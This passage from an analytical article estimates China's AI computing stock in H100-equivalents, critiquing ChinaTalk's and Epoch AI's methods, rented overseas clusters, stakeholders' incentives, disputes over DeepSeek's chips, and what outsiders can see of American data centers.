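ChinaTalk first estimates that inference, or running finished models, keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working continuously. The largest category is business use through APIs, at about 50,000, with a plausible range of 20,000 to 70,000. ChinaTalk got that figure by estimating American business use, partly from OpenAI's disclosures about its biggest customers, and assuming that China's was 40% as large. Recommendation systems for shopping and video apps use another 30,000. ChinaTalk attributes 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses, and is least confident in that figure.

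Chips that serve users aren't busy all the time, since traffic drops at night and operators keep some capacity for surges. ChinaTalk assumes that they work 55% of the time:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

To estimate training needs, ChinaTalk started with 1.5 times V3's reported GPU-hours and assumed how many runs and experiments twenty developers and state bodies carry out each year. It added allowances for video models, self-driving cars and other work, for a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 70 times the adjusted figure for V3. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilization, each provides 2,336 hours, so training requires about 128,000 H100e. Adding the inference chips brings the total to about 558,000 H100e, which ChinaTalk treats as the minimum needed for both.

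Finally, ChinaTalk allows for chips in transit, in reserve, in new clusters or between training runs. It divides the 558,000 by the share of the whole fleet in use, which it estimates at 20%, with a range of 10% to 30%. The middle column of the table gives the results.

| Share of the fleet in use | ChinaTalk's method: 558,000 ÷ share | Chips working at one moment: 271,000 ÷ share |
|---|---|---|
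| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 2.7 million H100e |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
| 30% | 1.9 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |

ChinaTalk says a change of one percentage point in this share moves the total by about 186,000 H100e. That is the average over the range from 10% to 30%. A one-point change moves the total by about 130,000 to 150,000 near 20%, and by about 500,000 between 10% and 11%.

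A larger problem is that the method appears to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle overnight or between training runs. Only about 271,000 are working at a given moment, made up of the 237,000 for inference and an average of about 34,000 for training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives the 1.4 million in the last column, half of ChinaTalk's result.

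The original calculation would be correct if 20% meant the share of chips that companies had put into service at all. That would leave about 2.2 million H100e in transit, in reserve or not yet running, which is hard to believe when companies are turning away customers and paying for compute in advance.

The workload figures are uncertain too. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour for business customers. Tencent says that users of its AI agent WorkBuddy consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day. At ChinaTalk's rate, that product alone would need about 5.2 million H100e, nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese companies combined, including rented chips.

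The likely explanation is that agents reread the same stored text many times, which takes far less computation than processing new text. DeepSeek's peak price for cached input is one-thirtieth of its price for new input. Outsiders therefore can't convert token counts into a number of chips without knowing how many tokens are cached and which model processes them.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million is almost identical to its supply-side total. The two researchers didn't share their numbers until both had finished, so neither copied the other, but the match adds little support for either number because any supply-side total between 1.9 and 5.6 million would have matched some share in the 10% to 30% range. The 558,000 figure depends less on guesses about idle chips, but it is less than a third of the 1.8 million H100e inside China in ChinaTalk's supply count. Even if the workload figures are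 right, it rules out only stocks far smaller than anyone now proposes.

Shortages are more useful for estimating how many chips a single company has than how many China has. When a service is turning customers away, its chips must be close to fully occupied, so outsiders don't have to guess the utilization rate. If Moonshot had published the number of tokens it processed on 19 July, and how many each type of chip could handle, outsiders could have estimated the number of chips serving K3. For China as a whole, shortages are good evidence that leading developers want more compute than they can get, especially for training, but outsiders can't use them to tell whether the country has one million H100e or three million.

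## Adding up the channels, and how wide the error is

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate, the most complete public one, adds up the four channels through which Chinese companies get compute. The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of the figures describe the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows how much of the total's uncertainty comes from each channel, calculated from the intervals. If the channels' errors are independent, each contribution grows roughly with the square of the interval's width, so the channels with the two widest intervals contribute the most.

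| Channel | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 43% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 9% |
| Rented compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 47% |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Legal imports and domestic chips make up almost half of the total but cause only a tenth of the uncertainty, so better sales data would hardly narrow the range. Even knowing the exact amount of rented compute would narrow it by only about a quarter, because the amount smuggled would still be uncertain.

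ChinaTalk's interval is wider than its own inputs justify. The four low ends add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.8 million, almost exactly the published limits. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four channels are at or below their low ends is about 1 in 160,000, and the combined interval is about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

The errors in estimates of smuggled and rented chips may partly cancel. A chip that a Malaysian cloud company buys may stay in Malaysia, where a Chinese customer can rent it, or be smuggled into China. An analyst who wrongly assumes that it went to China will count too many smuggled chips and may count too few rented ones.

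But ChinaTalk's smuggling figure is probably too low. Epoch AI's two methods support a median of about 600,000 H100e (interval 200,000 to 2 million). Using those figures raises the total to about 3.0 million H100e (interval roughly 2.2 to 4.5 million), of which about 2.0 million would be inside China (interval 1.4 to 3.2 million).

### Rented compute

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't buy, because US rules mainly controlled where sellers shipped a chip, not who used it over a network. Tom's Hardware reported in *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* that ByteDance isn't on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted organizations. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast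 Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

ChinaTalk estimated rented compute by giving each known overseas cluster a range of possible sizes and running a simulation. The largest input is a cluster that the American company Oracle provides to ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) credited that partnership with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. ChinaTalk also included Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, a cluster used by the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, and data centers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, whose size ranges it took from tenders and other reports. It then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered clusters.

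The table lists overseas sites and deals whose sizes have been published. The H100e figures for the three deals are based on an assumed 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip. Those for the two sites come from Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* and *Oracle Batam*, which rely partly on satellite images.

| Site or deal | Reported user | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | Not identified | H100s and B300s | 282,000 in January 2026; 584,000 in October |
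| Aolani, Malaysia | ByteDance | 36,000 Blackwells | 90,000 |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | Not identified | B200s and B300s | 84,000 |
| Japanese cloud provider | Tencent | 15,000 B200s | 38,000 |
| Data center in Indonesia | INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwells | 6,000 |

The three deals with named users come to about 134,000 H100e, or 13% of ChinaTalk's median for rented compute. Adding all of Nusajaya and Batam would raise the total to about 500,000 at Nusajaya's January size, or 800,000 at its October size. That assumes Chinese companies use every chip at both sites, and it could count some chips twice if Aolani's are in one of the Nusajaya buildings.

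Nusajaya is an obvious candidate for the ByteDance cluster, but Epoch AI lists its chip owner as unknown. DayOne, the data center company that runs Nusajaya, has another Johor campus at Kempas, which could hold some or all of ByteDance's chips. The October figure is also partly a projection. Images from the spring showed the last four buildings almost complete, and Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to fill them with chips. About 300,000 of the 584,000 H100e therefore depend on an assumed schedule.

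ByteDance's reported rental budget offers a rough check. Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs* describes a $7 billion budget for 2025 and calculates that it would pay for about 615,000 H100s for a year at $1.30 an hour. At $2 an hour, it would pay for 400,000. ByteDance denied the report, and the capacity of the known sites also makes it doubtful. Nusajaya grew from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 282,000 in January 2026, so for most of 2025 it probably had far less computing power than the budget would have paid for.

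Rented chips can train models as well as serve users. Tan reports that ByteDance and Alibaba trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which contradicts ChinaTalk's view that network delays probably rule out large runs there. Tan also argues that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells were orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. That is true of the largest American models, but in theory those chips could have pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 in about three weeks.

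### What the cloud companies don't disclose

ChinaTalk's multiplier for undiscovered clusters is a guess, and a separate estimate gives some idea of how much it adds. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates from public reports of rentals that Chinese companies rent at least 670,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's median is about 1.5 times that, so if both counted roughly the same clusters, ChinaTalk in effect assumed that outsiders had missed a third of the total.

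King also calculated an upper bound. Chip designers sold about 20 million H100e worldwide between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services left about 16 million, and subtracting the chips reserved for leading American AI developers left 11 million. After an adjustment for smaller buyers, about 9 million remained available to rent.

That bound is unrealistically high, since Chinese customers would have to rent all of those chips. King thought the true figure was probably near 670,000 if the reports were accurate. But a sum of known deals leaves out undisclosed ones, so the true figure is likely to be higher unless the reports exaggerate. They may overstate current use, because King's discussion of Malaysia includes capacity that Chinese companies will rent as well as capacity they already use.

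The cloud companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by disclosing what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms. Each percentage point of the 16 million H100e in King's calculation is 160,000 H100e, more than the three deals with named users combined. But the largest American providers won't disclose that share, and King knew of no provider that gives it to the US government either. ChinaTalk considers the "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, the least understood part of the market. It had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for capacity, but didn't know how many neoclouds had agreed.

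ChinaTalk points out that American customers could presumably use some of this rented capacity too, so it is a less certain measure of Chinese computing power than a count of chips in Chinese data centers. Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access may have reduced the rented capacity, and Tencent has said that its usable compute fell in the short term.

### China's share of the world's compute

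Published estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%, mainly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | China's share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold officially to Chinese companies | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| The same chips plus smuggled ones | About 9% | End of 2025 |
| ChinaTalk's four channels, including rented chips | About 14% | Mostly end of 2025 |
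| Performance of known large AI clusters | 15% | March 2025 |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which excludes smuggled and rented chips. In its smuggling report, Epoch AI put known smuggling at nearly 300,000 H100e, or about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. That implies a stock of nearly 1.2 million H100e from those two sources. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e gives about 1.9 million inside China, or 9% of the world's 20 million.

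ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China is close to Epoch AI's partly by luck, because two differences between them cancel out. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out the smaller Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, whose chips ChinaTalk puts at about 200,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about 200,000 higher than ChinaTalk's. Including the smaller designers and using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate gives slightly more than 2.0 million H100e, about a tenth of the world's stock.

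ChinaTalk described its total as "about an eighth" of the world's compute, though 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh. Rented chips account for most of the gap between that share and Epoch AI's. Epoch AI attributes a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so a chip that Oracle rents to ByteDance in Johor counts as American. The same chip is Malaysian by location and Chinese by use, so adding figures that use different definitions would count it more than once.

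China's 15% share of known clusters is still cited as its share of all compute. In *China's AI compute centers*, for example, Tao (2025) attributed to Epoch AI an estimate that China holds roughly 15% of global AI compute and the United States about 70%. The 15% figure comes from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covered only part of the world's clusters, so the figure's similarity to ChinaTalk's 14% is a coincidence.

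One American company, OpenAI, had a comparable amount. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that it was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. That is roughly right if only chips inside China are counted. But OpenAI rents nearly all of its compute, so a fairer comparison includes what Chinese companies rent, which puts OpenAI at about 60% of their combined total.

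China's stock has grown since then, but its share has probably fallen. If Huawei reaches Epoch AI's forecast of 880,000 H100e for 2026, smuggling continues at its 2025 rate, and about 100,000 H200s have arrived legally, the stock inside China would be about 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2026. Nvidia alone was expected to make about 23 million H100e that year, which would bring the world total to at least 43 million and China's share to 8% or less.

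### How far the methods agree

ChinaTalk's supply and demand estimates both came to about 2.8 million H100e, but the match means little because the demand estimate depends on a guess about how much of the fleet is in use. The demand method also can't distinguish the chips China has from the chips it would need. If the work of serving users grew fivefold in a year, the rate at which ChinaTalk says global use has been growing, the method would put China's fleet at about 11 million H100e at the end of 2026, far above any supply estimate.

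The supply estimates agree partly because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI share much of their data. If Epoch AI has misjudged Huawei's shipments, for instance, ChinaTalk's total has the same error. King also started from Epoch AI's world total and relied on the kind of press reports that ChinaTalk used for its rented clusters.

China's official total, about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, is a more independent check. ChinaTalk's estimates for legal and domestic chips add up to about 1.4 million, or about 2.0 million with 600,000 smuggled chips included. The official figure lies between the two, as expected if operators reported only some of their smuggled chips. It is good evidence that the stock inside China is not as small as half a million H100e or as large as five million, but it is not precise enough to show how many chips smugglers delivered.

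Nothing comparable exists for rented compute. The Chinese total covers capacity in China, and Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips under their owners. Rented compute, the largest of the four channels, therefore has the weakest support.

OpenAI published its total power capacity for the end of 2025, from which Epoch AI calculated the 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. If ByteDance published either its rented power capacity or its cloud compute spending, outsiders could estimate its rented chips in the same way.

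### What the totals leave out

All these totals assume every chip still works at its advertised speed. ChinaTalk says it made no allowance for burned-out chips. The oldest Nvidia chips in its count, the A100s and A800s, come to only about 100,000 H100e, so losing every one would lower the total by less than 4%. Failures may be more common among smuggled chips, which Nvidia doesn't service. If a fifth of ChinaTalk's smuggled chips were out of use, the total would fall by another 90,000 H100e, or 3%.

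Rated speed makes a larger difference. Epoch AI notes that Huawei became China's main source of new compute in 2025 only if chips are counted by rated speed, which may not reflect how Huawei's chips perform in practice. For training in 8-bit floating-point format, Huawei's 910B and 910C chips would count for roughly half as much. ChinaTalk's total would then fall from 2.8 million to about 2.5 million H100e, and the rented share would rise from 36% to 41%.

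A national total also doesn't show how many chips can work together on one training run. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with Huawei chips equivalent to about 123,000 H100s. That is more than the 81,000 at Huawei's own campus in Horinger, but about a fifth of the estimate for Nusajaya in Malaysia. Epoch AI also estimates that Nusajaya has more than twice as much compute per megawatt, because it assumes the site has newer Nvidia chips.

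Slow links between chips can limit the size of a training run even within one site. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's NVLink was more than ten times as fast as the standard connection used with the 910C. Huawei later developed faster links for large systems, but these had less than half of NVLink's bandwidth and weaker software support.

If all the chips at Ulanqab could work together at 30% of their 16-bit peak speed, they could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 60 days, more than eight times the estimated training compute of Kimi K3. But the run would have to coordinate about 160,000 910Cs, more than six times as many as Meituan may have used for LongCat-2.0. The scattering of China's chips is not a great obstacle to training models of K3's size, since a cluster of about 12,000 H800s would be enough. It would be a much greater obstacle for a developer trying to match the largest American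 runs.

### What intelligence agencies could add

American officials have given figures for individual channels, such as Huawei's production and smuggled chips. ChinaTalk wrote that it hoped the government secretly kept a credible estimate of the total.

Secret sources could help most with rented compute. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs much of US electronic spying, lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Most providers say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan writes that they technically could. Even without such monitoring, billing records could show how many chip-hours each Chinese customer bought. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centers outside the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

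The power Tan describes applies to American providers, so it might cover Oracle's records but not those of a Malaysian company such as Aolani. For chips inside China, agencies would need other sources, such as Huawei's internal production figures or the serial numbers of smuggled servers.

Classified information doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The Commerce Department presumably had some when it forecast Huawei's 2025 output, but its forecast was only about a quarter of the shipments IDC later reported.

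## Who gains from a high or a low figure

The Commerce Department's low forecast for Huawei also suited the department, which could cite it as a sign that export controls were working. Most people who publish figures on Chinese compute have something to gain from a high or a low one, and which they prefer can change with the argument they are making. That is a reason to check their figures, but it doesn't make the figures wrong. SemiAnalysis, for example, sells market data and had a commercial reason to publish a striking forecast of Huawei's 2025 shipments, yet the forecast proved accurate.

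### Chinese developers, Huawei and local governments

Chinese developers often gain from a low figure. AI companies usually boast about how many chips they have, partly to attract staff. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, by a researcher who trains models at the American institute Ai2, points out that a company short of chips gains more by boasting about how few it needed. The researcher admits he would probably do the same. A developer with banned chips also has a reason not to disclose them, because doing so could expose its suppliers and bring sanctions.

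A developer's interest reverses when it needs money. Liang Wenfeng told investors that compute was DeepSeek's biggest constraint while asking them to pay for more of it. Supporters of export controls repeat admissions like this. Wccftech's *Like Selling Nuclear Weapons to North Korea* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed H200 sales partly because companies like DeepSeek had said a lack of Nvidia chips was holding them back. His argument relies on the developers' own statements, so it isn't further evidence of a shortage.

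Huawei sells chips and cloud services, so it gains from a high figure. At a Huawei Cloud promotional event in August 2025, board member Tao Jingwen said that companies led by Huawei should already be able to "largely overcome" American limits on compute. That claim is too vague to test, but in the transcript included in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, he also claims 75.8 exaFLOP/s in Guizhou on more than 238,000 Ascend cards. This is about 318 trillion operations per second per card, within the published 16-bit range for the 910B. Tao's numbers are therefore consistent with each other, and the total equals about 77,000 H100e. Satellite images of Huawei's Guizhou sites could show whether they have enough cooling for that many cards.

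Local governments compete for data centers, and their subsidies give companies a reason to announce large ones. The authorities in Yiwu, the desert county where most of the 115,000 planned Nvidia chips were supposed to go, offered free electricity quotas and operating subsidies, according to The Decoder. The national industry ministry both sets targets for computing capacity and publishes the totals that show whether China has met them. Fear of American sanctions, by contrast, gives the owners of individual clusters a reason to hide them.

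### Nvidia, its critics and American officials

Nvidia wants permission to sell to China, so it benefits if Washington believes that smuggling is rare and Huawei is strong. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and the White House adviser David Sacks both argued that selling advanced chips to China discourages Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up.

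In January 2026 Nvidia said that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare", according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. ChinaTalk counts about 2.4 million Chinese-made AI chips sold to date. If Nvidia meant AI chips, its statement is true only if nearly every chip in civilian use is counted as spare.

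Nvidia's accounts are a better guide than its arguments, because it can face penalties for misreporting its sales. In August 2025 Huang told investors that China could be a $50 billion opportunity that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products there, a hope that depended on a change of policy. The results he was presenting showed no H20 sales in China for the quarter, as Geopolitechs noted.

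Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the cloud company with 50,000 missing chips. Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026) says US authorities had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. The reports are another reason to check Huang's denials of smuggling, but they don't show where Megaspeed's chips went.

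Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supports export controls. In a 2025 submission on those controls, it called Chinese chips inferior and warned that delaying new rules would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Both points favor stricter controls, and both can be true, since buyers have more reason to smuggle if domestic chips are poor. But some arguments for controls can't be tested against Chinese models, because they treat a good model as proof of widespread smuggling and a poor one as proof that controls work.

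In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei made the testable claim that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. Epoch AI's later median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be worth about $12 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case. Either smugglers hid more than he thought they could, or the estimate is too high.

Officials may know more than they can publish, but outsiders can't check an unsourced claim. Officials' interests also vary. An official defending current policy gains from signs that it works, while one seeking tougher enforcement gains from evidence of smuggling.

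### The dispute over DeepSeek's H100s

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but couldn't talk about them because of export controls. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) reports that he called this his "understanding" and gave no source. His explanation made DeepSeek's silence look like support for the claim, but DeepSeek would also have had nothing to disclose if it had no H100s.

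Wang had described the AI race as a war that the United States must win, and a secret stock of banned chips was a convenient explanation for DeepSeek's success. He also said that Scale AI's tests showed DeepSeek's R1 model matching or beating the best American ones. That admission is more credible than his chip count because it helped his argument less.

The first responses added little evidence. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Ted Mortonson of the investment firm Baird said he didn't much trust what Chinese companies say. Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, made the better objection that the $6 million training cost left out earlier research and experiments. His objection doesn't imply that DeepSeek reported anything falsely.

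Amodei had also said "50,000 H100's" in interviews, but corrected himself in a footnote to his essay. The reports had described a mix of Hopper chips, of which Patel and colleagues thought only about 10,000 were H100s. The correction cut the number of presumably smuggled chips by 80%. Since this weakened a claim that helped Amodei's case for controls, there is little reason to suspect his motives for the correction.

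A senior State Department official revived the H100 claim in June 2025, accusing DeepSeek of using shell companies to get around the controls. The number of H100s was unknown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired" H800s, Asia Times reported. Both statements could be true, because DeepSeek could have owned H100s without using them for the models Nvidia had in mind.

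Legal sales could easily have supplied the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported for V3. In congressional testimony, Gregory Allen noted that Nvidia had disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to October 2023, most of it while the H800 was legal. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, also says that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 largely on chips that Nvidia had sold legally. This claim helps Nvidia, but it also helps the think tank, which opposed H20 sales, because it supports the complaint that legal sales were the problem.

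Nobody has publicly confirmed or disproved the existence of the 10,000 H100s.

### Claims that later evidence tested

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government got this information, and predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

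Nine months later, a study of the models' published weights supported part of that claim. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, uses traces of the random weights that a model starts training with. The way a chip arranges those random numbers depends on how many processor cores it has. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting numbers and arrangements for matches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, while V4-Pro and Kimi K3 matched the GB200 or GB300. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

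DePue then tried to reproduce the traces on real chips. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) ("Traces of Nvidia Blackwell chips found in six AI models") reports that a B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of V4-Flash weights DePue tested, 445 of them exactly. An H100 couldn't reproduce them. DePue's former employer competes with DeepSeek, but that matters less here because others can rerun the search with the code he published. But by mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

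The result is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. It doesn't show that DeepSeek used them for the whole training run, since a developer can create the starting weights on one chip and train on another. It also doesn't show where the chips were. Mahadik (2026) notes in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that Chinese companies remotely use chips in countries such as Malaysia, so the developers may not have broken any law. The method can't settle the older dispute either, because H100s and H800s leave the same trace.

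The table compares this claim with four others from interested parties.

| Claim | Source and date | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s | Wang, January 2025 | Amodei and SemiAnalysis: 50,000 Hopper chips of three types |
| DeepSeek left compute out of its R1 paper to hide a larger stock | SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | DeepSeek reported using only 512 H800s |
| Huawei can make at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | Commerce Department, June 2025 | IDC reported about 812,000 shipped |
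| Huawei will ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | IDC reported about 812,000 shipped |
| DeepSeek trained its next model on Blackwells | US official, February 2026 | V4's weights match Blackwells; location unknown |

SemiAnalysis did well when it counted chips and apparently badly when it guessed what DeepSeek was hiding.

### Testing the 1.5 multiplier

ChinaTalk made a similar guess when it multiplied the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 by 1.5. Its only stated reason is that Chinese developers have strong incentives to understate their compute. Such incentives don't prove that DeepSeek underreported its hours, or that the right multiplier is 1.5 rather than 1.1 or 3.

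Unreported experiments can't justify the 1.5 multiplier either. Interconnects estimates that experiments for V3's pre-training used two to four times the compute DeepSeek reported, but DeepSeek disclosed that its figure excluded them. ChinaTalk also adds failed runs and research separately, so using the multiplier to cover them would count them twice.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) obtained internal Nvidia records that give the same figure as DeepSeek, 2.788 million hours, but they may not independently confirm it. Nvidia's engineers had worked with DeepSeek, so they might have known the true number. However, the sentence the committee quotes is nearly identical to one in the abstract of DeepSeek's report, and Nvidia's staff may have copied it. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had no reason to question the figure, because a low number made Nvidia's help look more valuable.

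Unemployment Labs calculates that V3 would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which fits the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. If the run had used 1.5 times as many hours, it would have needed about 3,100 chips to finish in the same number of days. The fit is only mild evidence against the multiplier, since the calculation uses DeepSeek's own token count and assumes 35% utilization.

A short training run could test DeepSeek's claim that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours. Another team could train a model of the same design on H800s for a few days, using DeepSeek's published methods, and measure the training speed. A result near 180,000 would show that DeepSeek's hours are credible for the number of tokens it stated, and would refute the multiplier unless DeepSeek had also understated the tokens. If several skilled teams could do no better than 270,000, ChinaTalk would have its first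 real support. The token count would still be unverified, as Amodei pointed out even while accepting the $6 million cost at face value. Only DeepSeek's logs or similar internal records could settle that.

The multiplier makes little difference to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. Even if every training hour in that estimate depended on it, removing it would lower the minimum for training and serving together by only 8%, from 558,000 to about 516,000 H100e. The chips needed for training would fall from 128,000 to 85,000 H100e.

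### Which statements to trust

Statements that hurt the speaker's own case deserve extra weight. Amodei's acceptance of the $6 million figure is one example, because others were using it to argue that export controls had failed. But an apparent admission can also serve the speaker. When Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it couldn't make enough Ascends to meet demand, it was also telling customers that its chips were popular.

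Statements that carry legal penalties, such as Nvidia's accounts and Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea in the Supermicro case, are also more reliable, but only for what they cover. Neither the accounts nor the plea shows how many chips reached China.

Agreement between opponents is valuable if each side has its own evidence. DeepSeek, Nvidia and a fierce critic of Nvidia in Congress have all used 2.788 million GPU-hours, but the other two may be relying on DeepSeek's word. The Chinese government's national total and ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China support each other much better, because they come from largely different data.

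## What China can see of American training and data centers

An analyst in China can count American chips more easily than an American can count Chinese ones. US companies need local permits to build, listed companies report their spending, and researchers publish results that anyone can download. But the leading American developers disclose very little about their training runs.

### Permits, filings and satellite images

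Epoch AI's open database of data centers is the easiest place to start. In late November 2026 it listed 96 sites, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. For the largest, it names the owner and estimates the power and computing capacity.

Much of the evidence behind the database is also public. Local governments usually post the air-quality permits for backup generators online, and sites that generate their own electricity from gas need air-quality permits too. Epoch AI has also used a tax agreement for a data center called Goodnight, the grid operator MISO's announcements of large new customers, and a building contractor's account of its work on Meta's Hyperion site.

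Satellite images are cheap. Images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are free, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that sharper commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. One set of commercial images covering 10 square kilometers at each of the 96 sites would cost between about $14,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars. A Chinese agency that couldn't buy from Western suppliers could use China's own imaging satellites.

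Researchers estimate who owns the chips by combining sales figures with companies' financial disclosures and capital spending. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself, accounted for almost 4 million of Google's 5 million, with an uncertainty interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

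No complete public list of American data centers exists, and Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI compute. Outsiders usually estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment, but this doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside and can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Plans are also a poor guide to dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that five American sites would each pass 1 gigawatt of total power during 2026. According to Epoch AI's later figures, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana and Colossus 2 in Tennessee had clearly passed that level by late November 2026, and Stargate Abilene in Texas had at least come very close. Microsoft's site near Atlanta had 636 megawatts of IT power, or at most about 950 megawatts with cooling and other overheads. Meta's Prometheus wasn't among the five largest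 sites, so it was well below 1 gigawatt unless Epoch AI counts its buildings separately. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100e instead of the predicted 1.4 million.

### Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene shows how much an outsider can learn about one site. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe, the developer, gave the site's power capacity and number of AI chips in a 2024 report, so analysts don't have to rely on images alone.

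The images give several separate ways to estimate the site's power. They show rows of cooling units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI identified as air-cooled chillers, as well as substations and gas turbines.

Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power. Some were directly reported capacities, and it calculated others from the cooling equipment or the chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent. The highest is 37% above the lowest, a narrow range for independent methods. A figure near the bottom of the range is plausible because substations and cooling equipment may have spare capacity.

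In late November 2026 the whole site had 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1.02 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Adding the usual overheads brings total power to roughly 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts, or about seven or eight buildings at 147 megawatts each. With the same chips, the site's compute would be about 960,000 H100e under the lowest of the six estimates and 1.3 million under the highest.

Repeating this work from China would take some skill but no secret information. A Chinese analyst could also read Epoch AI's answer, or check it against the six sources.

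### What the records don't show

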